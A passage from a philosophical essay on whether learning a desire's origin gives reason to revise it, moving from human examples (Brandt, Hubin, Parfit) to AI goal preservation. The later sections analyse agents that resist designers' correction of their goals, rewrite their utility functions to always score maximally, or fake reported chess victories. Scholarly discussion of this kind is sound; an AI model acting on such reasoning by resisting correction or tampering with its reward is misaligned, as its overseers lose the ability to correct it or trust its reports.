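Learning about evolution can have the same effect. Suppose Ines wants to be healthy and likes sweet food. She treats her liking for a food as a sign that it is nourishing, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the sign is right. Food that nourishes her is worth 10 to her, and food that doesn't is worth 0. In a café, she chooses a honey cake over a bowl of soup that she knows is worth 5.

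Then Ines reads that selection tuned her liking for sweetness to a time when food was scarce and most sweet things were fruit. She decides that sweetness is a poor guide to what is nourishing in a café, and lowers the chance to 0.3. The expected value of the cake changes like this:

before: 0.8 × 10 = 8

after: 0.3 × 10 = 3

She should now choose the soup, as she should whenever the chance is below 0.5. The values of 10, 0 and 5 haven't changed. Her liking for sweetness may not have changed either, and the cake might taste just as good as before.

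The history of her liking matters to Ines only because she can learn something about the cake from it. If she had already read a full list of what was in the cake, the history would have added nothing. Learning where a liking came from can also make it more trustworthy. If Ines learned that she craves salt mainly when her body has lost a lot of it, she would have more reason to follow that craving.

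Karl, at the next table, likes sweetness for its own sake. The taste of the cake is worth 8 to him and the soup is worth 5. He can read the same article and agree with every word, but it gives him no reason to change his order.

Many people are somewhere between Ines and Karl. Suppose that the taste of the cake is worth 3 to Ines in addition to any nourishment. After reading the article, she should value the cake at 6, down from 11, and still choose it. If the taste were worth only 1, she should value the cake at 4 and switch to the soup. The right choice therefore depends on how much of her desire for sweet food is a desire for health, which she may not know.

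### Means that look like ends

People can be wrong about which of their desires are ultimate. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed checking whether a desire would persist if you put all thoughts about the probable consequences out of your mind. That is roughly his definition of an intrinsic desire, which Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*.

Suppose Greta has saved money all her life and thinks she wants a large bank balance for its own sake. Her sister reminds her that she started saving in the winter when their parents couldn't pay for heating. Greta tries to imagine having the money while ignoring everything it could buy or prevent, and finds she doesn't care about it. She had wanted to be sure she would never be that cold again, and she saved enough for that ten years ago, so she now has a reason to spend some of the rest.

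Her sister's story suggested what to check, but it couldn't settle whether Greta wanted the money for its own sake. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) points out that whether a desire is basic, his word for ultimate, depends on how it relates to the person's present beliefs and other desires, not on how it began. He imagines someone who has associated turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink for so long that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. The same could have happened to Greta. She would then still have wanted the money after ignoring its uses, and the story about the heating would have given her no reason to spend it.

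### Wanting to do whatever is right

Some ultimate desires are ones a person can't work out how to satisfy without moral beliefs. Suppose Daniel wants to do whatever is objectively right. He gives to the local children's hospital because he believes he owes more to children nearby than to children far away. Then he reads Greene's suggestion that we might be unmoved by distant children only because our ancestors could not interact with distant people. Daniel begins to doubt that distance matters morally, and sends half the money abroad.

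But Kahane argues that evolution also explains why we think we ought to help anyone at all. So Greene's suggestion leaves open whether we should help distant children too or needn't help any. Kahane thinks the evolutionary story supports the second possibility. He compares the first to advising a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Telling him to count all the grass in the world, because his backyard isn't special, is no improvement if counting grass is pointless.

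If Daniel accepts Kahane's argument, he will want to do what is right as much as before, but he will no longer know whether that involves giving money to anyone. His wife, Ruth, gives to the same hospital because she wants the children to get well. The argument may undermine any moral beliefs she has, but her desire doesn't depend on them.

A debunking argument is therefore a much greater threat to someone whose only ultimate desire is to do what is right than to someone who cares about other people directly. Most people probably have both motives, so they would still have some reason to help others even if they came to doubt all their moral beliefs. Kahane's argument presupposes objectivism, so an antirealist might never have Daniel's problem.

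### Minding where a desire came from

A person can also have a desire about the origins of their other desires. Suppose Yusuf learns that he prefers one brand of running shoe because of an advertising campaign, and he has always wanted advertisers to have no influence on him. He now has a reason to resist the preference. Someone who didn't mind advertisers' influence could learn the same thing and keep buying the shoes. Like Frankfurt's account of endorsement, this explanation appeals to a desire about a desire, but it doesn't require every desire to be backed by another desire.

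A desire can still give you a reason to act when you have a reason to get rid of it. Hubin calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it gives the person no reason to satisfy it. In his example, wanting to watch the late show every night might be irrational, because it gets in the way of things that matter more to you, without being impotent. You may have good reason to cure yourself of the desire, but while you have it, it still counts in favour of watching. Similarly, Yusuf's preference still counts in favour of buying the shoes, and if every other brand gives him blisters, he may decide to put up with having been influenced.

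Yusuf's wish to resist advertisers must also have come from somewhere. Perhaps an uncle who hated advertising lectured him about it when he was a boy. If Yusuf objects only to influence from advertisers, learning this doesn't matter. If he objects to every influence he didn't choose, he has the same reason to resist his uncle's influence as the advertisers', and he will have to decide what he minds about such influences.

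### Conflicts that can be settled in more than one way

Most people's values are too vague to settle every conflict between them. Suppose Tomasz has to choose between a job abroad and staying near his parents, whom he visits every week. The job is worth 6 to him, but any figure from 4 to 8 would be an equally fair statement of how much he values the visits. His values therefore don't determine whether he should go.

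Then Tomasz remembers that his grandmother used to praise him for being the one who would never leave, and he suspects this is why he feels such a strong pull to stay. He might decide to give that pull less weight, settle on a figure near 4 and take the job. Someone else with the same values might be touched by the memory, settle on a figure near 8 and stay. Neither would be making a mistake.

The memory affected how Tomasz settled a question that his values had left open. It isn't evidence of what the visits were worth to him, because there was no exact figure to discover. If the job had been worth 10 to him, he would have taken it whatever figure from 4 to 8 he gave the visits, and the memory would have made no difference.

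### Impulses as evidence of what one values

People may also not fully know what they value. Hubin says in a note that people have fleeting desires that none of their real values support, and that these desires may not give them reasons to act. He suggests that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term than "desire" for what does give reasons. If he is right, an impulse can be evidence of what someone values without being one of their values.

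Suppose Claire wakes up with a strong urge to leave her office job and live alone on an island. She can't tell whether she values solitude for its own sake or is just tired of her colleagues, and before the urge she thought the two equally likely. She estimates that she would have a 60% chance of feeling such an urge if she valued solitude for its own sake and a 20% chance if she didn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so the urge raises the probability that she values solitude for its own sake from 50% to 75%.

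At work she learns that everyone who watched last night's documentary about lighthouse keepers has the same urge, including two people who dislike being alone. She watched it too. She now thinks the documentary would have given her the urge with probability 0.6 whether or not she valued solitude. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to 1, and the probability that she values solitude returns to 50%.

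This could easily change what she does. Suppose that moving would be worth 10 to Claire if she values solitude and 0 if she doesn't, while staying is worth 6. If she is 75% confident that she values solitude, moving has an expected value of 7.5, so she should go. At 50%, the expected value is 5, so she should stay. Her decision changes because she has become less sure that she ever valued solitude, though a friend who saw her unpacking might think she had stopped valuing it.

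Claire's urge is evidence for her belief that she values solitude for its own sake. That belief can be false, and learning that the urge came from the documentary can undermine her grounds for it, just as a high thermometer reading is weak evidence of hot weather if someone has been holding the thermometer over a kettle.

The origin of the urge matters here, though, not the origin of the value. The documentary makes the urge weaker evidence because it would have produced that urge even in someone who didn't value solitude. Suppose instead that a film Claire saw at fifteen made her value solitude, and that she has spent every holiday alone since. Learning about the film's effect would not make those holidays weaker evidence of what she values. The same was true of the pill that made Owen value fairness.

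Reasoning like Claire's works only if there is a fact about what she values apart from her urges. Fehige's test, which asks what would please you in a cool hour, supplies one. But if Claire has never been alone for more than an afternoon, there may be no fact yet about whether she values solitude. She is then more like Tomasz, and has to decide, though she had hoped to discover the answer.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

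Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) offers a general test for desires, including intrinsic ones. In what Brandt calls "cognitive psychotherapy", you repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt thinks we should define "good" as what it is rational to desire in this sense.

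*Goodness and Rational Desire*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008), explains that "available" information includes everything you could in theory find out using the science of your time. You represent it in an "ideally vivid" way if you are alert, picture it in plenty of detail and have no doubt that it is true. Sennett adds that nobody may help the process along with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation exercises. Brandt wanted the process to rely only on facts and logic, without value judgements.

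He expected facts to change desires because of how he thought people acquire them. On his account, we come to want many kinds of thing because we associate them with pleasant experiences, and we can unlearn those associations. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, says the most important way of doing so for his argument is discrimination, in which you remind yourself how the thing you want differs from similar things. Thinking about where a desire came from can help with this. Piper describes four kinds of mistaken desire that Brandt hoped to correct:

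- *Desires that depend on false beliefs.* You want to be a stockbroker because you think your parents want you to be financially secure, but they care more about whether you are happy.
- *Desires that come from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience.* You dislike the idea of a low-prestige job that you might find quite satisfying.
- *Desires that generalise from untypical examples.* A dog once bit you, and you now avoid all dogs.
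- *Desires that severe early deprivation produced.* You were poor as a child and now can't stop accumulating wealth.

The first kind is like the wish to jump into the canal. The second and third also seem to involve beliefs, about what the job would be like or what most dogs do, so they can be corrected without debunking an ultimate desire. A desire that came from deprivation is the hardest case. Greta could correct hers because she had wanted money as a means to something else. If she had wanted it for its own sake, it isn't clear what mistake vivid memories of a cold house would have corrected.

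Brandt later extended the list to seven defects that reflection might reveal, in an abstract included in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998). The additions include the influence of temporary motivational states and of suggestions by teachers. He also writes that many events are pleasant for evolutionary reasons, but he doesn't count an evolutionary origin as a defect. So on his view, Karl's love of sweetness isn't irrational just because selection gave it to him. It might still be irrational if it would disappear once he vividly imagined what sugar does to his teeth.

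### Desires that survive

Some desires that look irrational would pass the test. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to himself and an alcoholic who has lost his family, friends and job. If no amount of information would remove their cravings, the cravings count as rational. Brandt accepted that some desires might resist extinction because the person had learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these "qualify as rational" by his definition.

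Piper doubts that reflecting on origins would remove many of the desires Brandt had in mind. Someone who wants a wealthy lifestyle might reflect on their childhood poverty, congratulate themselves on how far they have come, and want the lifestyle even more. The test therefore seems least able to correct the desires whose origins affected the person most deeply.

Sennett suggests that we might sort desires into three groups instead of two. Exposure to the facts would weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and have no effect on the rest, which would be neither. A Humean might like the third group because it allows for ultimate desires that are neither rational nor irrational. But the alcoholic's craving would belong there too, and we would still assign desires to the other two groups by how exposure affects them, whatever the reason for the effect.

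### Losing a desire without a reason

Hubin also argues that it doesn't matter in itself if a desire would fail the test. Suppose you want tripe for dinner, but would stop wanting it if you repeatedly and vividly imagined where tripe comes from. He can't see why this should count against eating it. Or suppose your desire to spend your life with someone would not survive knowing every thought they have ever had. You will never know all those thoughts, so this doesn't seem to give you any reason to leave.

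In these cases the desire might disappear because you are squeamish or insecure. Hubin adds that vivid awareness of the facts might put someone's brain into an electrochemical state that destroyed their capacity to desire anything. This would not be evidence of whether their original desires were rational.

Hubin contrasts these cases with a friend who wants to make money and is about to invest in a company called Megamotors, whose shares are about to crash. Her desire to invest would not survive a vivid awareness of the coming crash, and she should not invest. But according to Hubin, she shouldn't invest because she wants to make money and these shares will lose it, not because her desire would disappear. She would have this reason not to invest even if she had become so fond of the company that no warning could put her off. In Hubin's terms, what matters is whether the desire *should* survive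 that awareness, not whether it would.

A fact can change someone's desires without giving them a reason, and the reverse is also possible. Hubin describes a person who wants a certain result and knows that an action would bring it about with no downside for her. Because of some oddity in her brain, reflecting vividly on this fact would never make her want to perform the action. The fact still gives her a reason to perform it.

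This suggests a way to tell rational revision from mere causal change. Learning where a desire came from gives you a reason to revise it, or at least to stop acting on it, if what you learn bears on a belief or another desire in the right way. For example, it might cast doubt on a belief the desire depends on, or reveal a conflict with something else you want. If what you learn changes the desire in some other way, it causes the change without giving you a reason for it.

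Suppose Hal and Petra learned to love choral singing from the same teacher, and discover years later that he was cruel and lied to his pupils. Hal had kept singing mainly because the teacher told him he had a rare talent, and he wanted to use it. He now has a reason to reconsider whether to continue. Petra sang for the sake of singing, but now she can't hear a choir without thinking of the teacher, and after a few months she no longer wants to sing. The discovery changed what she wanted without giving her a reason to want something different.

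The Humean needn't fault Petra. If she no longer wants to sing and singing serves nothing else she wants, she has no reason to go to rehearsals. But if a third friend who loved singing for its own sake learned about the teacher and went on singing happily, Petra would have no grounds for calling that friend irrational.

Piper makes a related criticism in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She thinks Brandt confuses conditioning, a psychological process, with rational deliberation. His test might help us tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. Loeb (1995) also blames the "causal approach" for the failure of all theories that define what is good for people by how they would respond to full information.

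Peter Railton tried to improve on Brandt's approach by asking what an idealised version of you, who could take in all the relevant facts, would want for you. The answer then doesn't depend on your own limited ability to absorb information. But we would still have to know whether the idealised version should be squeamish about tripe. To remove every reaction that isn't a response to a reason, we would already need to know which facts are reasons. Loeb worries instead that the idealisation weakens the connection between what is good for you and what you yourself want.

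Brandt gave two reasons for caring whether our desires pass his test. People prefer to have rational desires, because they feel a kind of dissonance otherwise, and irrational desires tend to make people less happy. Hubin agrees that most people have some reason to want rational desires, but thinks this reason always comes from something they already want or value. Brandt admits that his argument doesn't work for someone who cares about neither happiness nor avoiding dissonance. Someone who wants their desires to pass Brandt's test is therefore in much the same position as Yusuf, who wanted his preferences to be free of advertising.

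The test may still be useful in practice, because people often know a fact without giving it much weight. Someone who wants children may know about the dirty nappies and sleepless nights but never have imagined a whole month of them. Imagining it may teach her something relevant to her decision, such as how much she values her quiet evenings, or it may only put her in a bad mood. She may find it hard to tell which has happened, so it would help to ask herself again after a good night's sleep.

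## Would a rational agent preserve a goal it knows to be arbitrary?

Most people have several ultimate desires, so learning where a preference came from can bring it into conflict with something else they want, as happened with Yusuf and his running shoes. Writers on artificial intelligence often discuss a simpler agent that has a single final goal, has no false beliefs about how to achieve it, and can rewrite that goal. If this agent learns that it has its goal only by accident, it's hard to see what reason it could have to adopt another.

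The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to keep its goal. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues explain in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), he reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. He called this tendency a "drive", by which, according to *Instrumental succession*, he meant a disposition, not a psychological state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012, 2014) calls it goal-content integrity and includes it in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with nearly any final goal.

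In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he took it, he would kill without regret. But he has to decide while he still wants people to live, so he refuses. If someone then told him that he hates killing only because of the way his parents raised him, he should still refuse, because the pill would lead to just as many deaths and he would still want to prevent them.

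Gandhi presumably also believes that killing is wrong, which complicates the example. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that such a belief might give an agent a separate reason to keep its goal. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so its supporters can't rely on that reason. A goal that nobody would defend on moral grounds is a better test case.

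### A million paperclips or ten

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to maximise paperclip production and is wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a criterion for which goal is better. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips.

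Suppose the AI expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only the 10 already in the machine if it switches to a goal about ecosystems. Judged by its present goal, those outcomes are worth 1,000,000 and 10. After the switch, it would be satisfied with 10 paperclips and a healthy forest, but that satisfaction has no value under its present goal.

Then the AI discovers that its designer chose paperclips by opening an office catalogue at a random page. It now correctly believes that its goal is arbitrary. But the numbers are still 1,000,000 and 10, because how the designer chose the goal doesn't affect how many paperclips either choice would produce. Unlike the forecast in the farmer's decision about his hay, this news doesn't change the relevant probabilities.

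The discovery matters only if the AI also cares whether its goal is arbitrary. Let w be the number of paperclips it would give up to replace an arbitrary goal with one that isn't. The two choices are then worth:

keep the goal: 1,000,000

drop the goal: 10 + w

So it should drop the goal only if w is more than 999,990. If it minds arbitrariness less than that, it should keep making paperclips, though it would have preferred its goal to have a better origin. The threshold depends on how many paperclips the AI expects to make. If it expected to make only 1,000, it should drop the goal if w were more than 990.

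For an AI that minds this much, learning where its goal came from can change its decision. Suppose w is 2,000,000, and before finding the catalogue the AI thought there was a 10% chance that its goal was arbitrary. Dropping the goal was then worth 10 + (0.1 × 2,000,000), or 200,010, so it kept the goal. Once it is certain that the goal is arbitrary, dropping it is worth 2,000,010, so it should drop the goal. But this assumes that the new goal won't be arbitrary. If there is a 60% chance that it will be, dropping the old one is worth only 10 + (0.4 × 2,000,000), or 800,010, and the AI should keep making paperclips.

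Häggström reports that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. He answered that if it did, its original goal was more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier" than simply to maximise paperclips. This is a fair answer about an imaginary agent whose goal we have stipulated, but it is less satisfactory for a real system, because we could explain away any change of goal by saying that the system had a more complicated goal all along. To test whether a real agent preserves its goal, we would need to identify the goal before the agent could change it.

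In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what instrumentally rational agents would choose if their intrinsic desires were literally arbitrary, selected at random. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, which supports Bostrom's view, though many agents could still choose not to preserve them.

### Agents that judge the future differently

The paperclip calculation assumes that the AI can foresee what it would do after changing its goal and that it judges the results by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues show what can happen without these assumptions.

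In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. (In another version, the second part selects the agent's next policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.) The agent can make any modification at any time. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor, γ, makes later steps count for less, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

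Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
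- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how it would behave after the change.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and honest play is worth 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the rewrite, the AI would be indifferent between moves, and its play would be worth only 0.1 per step by the original standard, for a total of 1.

| Agent | Value it assigns to leaving its utility function alone | Value it assigns to rewriting it | What it does |
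|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

The ignorant agent might ruin its chess by accident, since it sees no difference between the two choices. The hedonistic agent has a reason to rewrite its goal, and in the worst case it would then care only about surviving so that nobody could change the goal back. But a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only ever modify itself into agents that also choose optimally by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, while Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes at most harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

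"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is "realistic", meaning that it anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates them with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of that utility function. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal and want to correct it, the agent will resist. The result also doesn't rule out a chess AI tampering with the chess program so that it reports victories that never happened.

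The proof doesn't show that a rational agent has to be realistic. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because that is what such agents maximise. The model also leaves out an agent that would sacrifice paperclips to avoid having an arbitrary goal. Utility functions in the model can depend on what happens in the world but not on how the agent has modified itself, so the agent can't directly value getting rid of a goal.

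A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that having a fixed goal explains why an agent resists changes to that goal, but not why it came to have a fixed goal. The suggested answer is that goals start out unstable and become more stable because agents with stable goals are better at getting results. This seems plausible, because an agent whose goal changed from day to day would still have a reason each day to fix its current goal in place. Otherwise, it would work on something else the next day.

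People may keep their goals without making any such calculation. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, suggests that decision making may involve separate algorithms for choosing goals and for carrying them out. If so, someone could keep pursuing a goal simply because the process for carrying it out doesn't include reconsidering it.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

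Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current one. This can happen because an agent sometimes does better by its present goal if it gives that goal up. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* therefore goes too far in saying that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

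Omohundro reportedly gave three exceptions to his claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals. An agent may care about the form of its own utility function, as an AI does if it minds having an arbitrary goal. It may need the memory that its utility function takes up. Or it may be able to influence other agents by letting them see it change its goal.

Miller and colleagues develop the third exception with a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose the AI gains 100 paperclips if she is nice and loses 20 if it rewards her. Once Alice has been nice, the AI would only lose paperclips by keeping its promise. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean, and the AI gets nothing. But if the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is worse for it than losing 20 paperclips, Alice can trust it. She is nice, the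 AI rewards her, and it ends up 80 paperclips better off by its original goal.

This works only if other agents can observe at least part of the AI's utility function and their behavior matters to the AI. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such changes. Miller and colleagues think an AI surrounded by equally powerful rivals might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive.

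In Häggström's example, a paperclip maximiser gives up its goal entirely. A stronger AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures it, reads its source code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

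(Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical decision theories, causal and evidential, but apparently not under the newer functional decision theory. Part of the motivation for that theory is to protect agents from this kind of blackmail, since there is little point in threatening an agent if you can tell that it won't give in.)

The ultimatum succeeds because it changes how many paperclips there will be. The catalogue didn't, so it gave the AI no reason to switch.

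### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues accept that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, but they deny that dropping it would be a mistake. They distinguish means-rationality, which concerns whether an agent takes suitable means to its ends, from ends-rationality, which concerns whether it has reasons for choosing those ends. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. They call this the timing problem.

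In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. On the first day she had the goal and was acting on it by painting. They conclude that she was never means-irrational.

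The natural reply is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that pressing is a necessary means to that goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need later, as Marian would if she poured away the second day's paint. But they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. They argue that abandoning a goal cannot make you fail to achieve it while you still have it, because the failure comes only after the goal has gone.

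This answer seems to rest on a confusion between failing to achieve a goal and failing to take the means to it. If Marian pressed the button and painted carefully, and a storm then ruined the wall, she would fail without being irrational. She would still be irrational if she did nothing and a neighbour happened to finish the wall for her, even though her goal would be achieved. She is irrational because she doesn't take the necessary step on the first day, when she still has the goal.

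The answer also seems to excuse too much. Suppose Nora is dying and wants her daughter's life to go well, but her daughter will lose their home unless Nora signs a will. Nora won't have any goals by the time the home is lost, so by the same reasoning it would not be means-irrational for her to leave the will unsigned. Yet it plainly would be if she still wants her daughter to be secure. Southan and colleagues could answer that a will is an ordinary means, while their exception covers only the goal itself. But their reason for the exception is that the failure comes after the agent has stopped having the goal, and that is true of Nora too.

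Another defence of their conclusion relies on a wide-scope requirement, under which rationality requires you either to take the necessary means to your end or to give up the end. Marian would meet this requirement if she stopped wanting a blue wall as soon as she saw the button. In the example, however, she does neither, because she goes on wanting a blue wall for the rest of the day without taking a step she knows is necessary. The timing problem is therefore more convincing for an agent that simply stops having a goal than for one that arranges to lose it later.

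### Scoring the future by present or future goals

The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of agent. Let V₀ be the standard by which an agent values things now, Vₜ the standard it will have at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent could follow either of two rules:

present-goal rule: maximise the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times

future-goal rule: maximise the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) over all future times

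Under the present-goal rule, Marian should press the button because, by her present standard, a blue wall is better at every later time. Under the future-goal rule, she should try to acquire an easily satisfied goal, such as wanting every wall to stay the colour it is. The first rule corresponds to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent and the second to their hedonistic agent.

Southan and colleagues claim that dropping a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that it satisfies anything, so they need not have the future-goal rule in mind, though some critics have assumed they must. We might instead count a goal's failure only if the agent still has the goal when it fails. If Marian is sure to finish the wall once she presses the button, she will have no failures either way, so she may press it or not.

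But suppose there is a 10% chance that rain will ruin the wall. Pressing the button then brings an expected 0.1 failures, while not pressing it brings none. An agent that tried to minimise failures in this sense would drop every difficult goal. Southan and colleagues don't say that agents should do this, but then it is unclear why the absence of a later failure should excuse Marian on the first day.

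An AI that follows the present-goal rule will press the button whether or not we call refusing irrational. Southan, replying to readers of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, agreed that future AI systems could plausibly have such preferences. But he objected that this argument for goal preservation needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom would like, because they wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence, however alien. He seems to be right. Everitt and colleagues' theorem describes what a realistic agent will do, and we need some further reason to expect a particular system to be one.

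Even if Southan and colleagues are right about Marian, their argument doesn't make arbitrariness a reason to drop a goal. If dropping a goal is never means-irrational, the paperclip maximiser may drop its goal after finding the catalogue, but it could also have done so before, and it could drop a goal its designer had chosen after years of careful thought. A goal's origin would matter only to ends-rationality, which the instrumental convergence thesis leaves out.

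### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Bostrom and Omohundro also expect intelligent agents to improve themselves, since greater abilities help with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that this aim can conflict with goal preservation. If an AI can't be sure that its improved version will share its goals, it may have the same reason to fear that version as people have to fear a powerful AI. (Salib says that we can take words like "fear" as metaphors, provided that the AI acts as if it had such states.)

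An AI may find it hard to pass its goal on to a successor. If its reward function rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, a copy will reward the successor only for the successor's own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by having its successor share the same function instead of a copy, or by retraining itself. Salib thinks even this might fail because of "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. Its successor might find that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard the metal as wasted.

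Salib describes an experiment in which this kind of thing happened. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys at least as much as opening chests.

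Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and ensuring that an improved version shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and ensuring shared goals the hardest. He therefore expects an AI of roughly human ability to prefer a pause until it can ensure shared goals, though people could go on improving it anyway.

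The preference also depends on the odds. Suppose an improved version of the paperclip maximiser would make 100,000,000 paperclips if it kept the goal and 10 if it didn't, while the present version would make 1,000,000. If there is a 50% chance that the goal survives, the expected result of improving is 50,000,005 paperclips, so the AI should take the risk. It should refuse only if that chance is below about 1%. Salib has a good answer if the AI can wait. Suppose that research would raise the chance to 90%, with no drawback except the delay. The expected result of improving afterwards would be 90,000,001 paperclips, so the AI should do the research first. But if a rival or its own designers might replace it in the meantime, it may do better to take the risk at once.

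An AI that valued bending metal could learn that its training was supposed to make it value paperclips. Salib thinks this needn't change its priorities, and compares the AI to people who learn about evolution. We know that selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but few of us have decided to value reproduction above everything else. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile, which would be a terrible trade by the values most people have.

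## Does intelligence bring the power to judge ultimate ends?

If reasoning only tells us how to get what we want, people who learn that evolution shaped their values can keep those values without making any mistake in reasoning. But if ends-rationality exists, wanting something for its own sake can be a mistake, and a good enough reasoner might notice it. The reasoner would then have a reason to drop the goal because of what the goal is, regardless of where it came from.

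### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit invented the best-known example of an end that seems irrational in itself. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he describes a man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If he had to choose between a mild pain on Monday and great agony on Tuesday, he would choose the agony. He needn't be mistaken about how much it will hurt. Parfit says the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, because it is much worse, and that the day it falls on gives him no reason to prefer it.

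Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses such examples against Hume's followers. He agrees with them that the desires involved in feeling physical pain or pleasure can't be irrational in themselves. But he thinks it is irrational to care less about some future pains than about others that are equally bad only because of when they will occur. He says the same about a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but won't help people a mile and a quarter away. The man cares much less about people more than a mile away, and isn't just following a policy to limit his giving.

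These desires are arbitrary because of where they draw a line, whereas the paperclip maximiser's goal was arbitrary because its designer picked it at random from a catalogue. Parfit would object just as much to an indifference to Tuesdays that wise parents had instilled after years of thought. So even if he is right that some ultimate desires are irrational, it doesn't follow that learning a desire's origin counts against it. But someone who accepted his view could ask whether the process that gave them their ends was likely to avoid irrational ones, which is the kind of question a debunking argument depends on.

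Parfit's objection to arbitrary lines also rules out fewer ends than we might hope. He says that someone with no concern for other people is deplorable but may not be irrational. An AI that values all paperclips equally, whatever day it makes them, doesn't seem to draw the kind of line he objects to.

### Street's coherent eccentric

In a 2009 paper, Street defended the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays as an "ideally coherent eccentric", someone whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising the paper, she distinguishes two ways of imagining him.

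His preferences might change at midnight, in which case he would schedule an agonizing operation for Tuesday, wake up that day horrified, and try to cancel it. He would be rather like two people working against each other, which could explain why his choice seems wrong to us.

He might instead be just as indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this version of him Indy, and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to put off painful operations until Tuesday.

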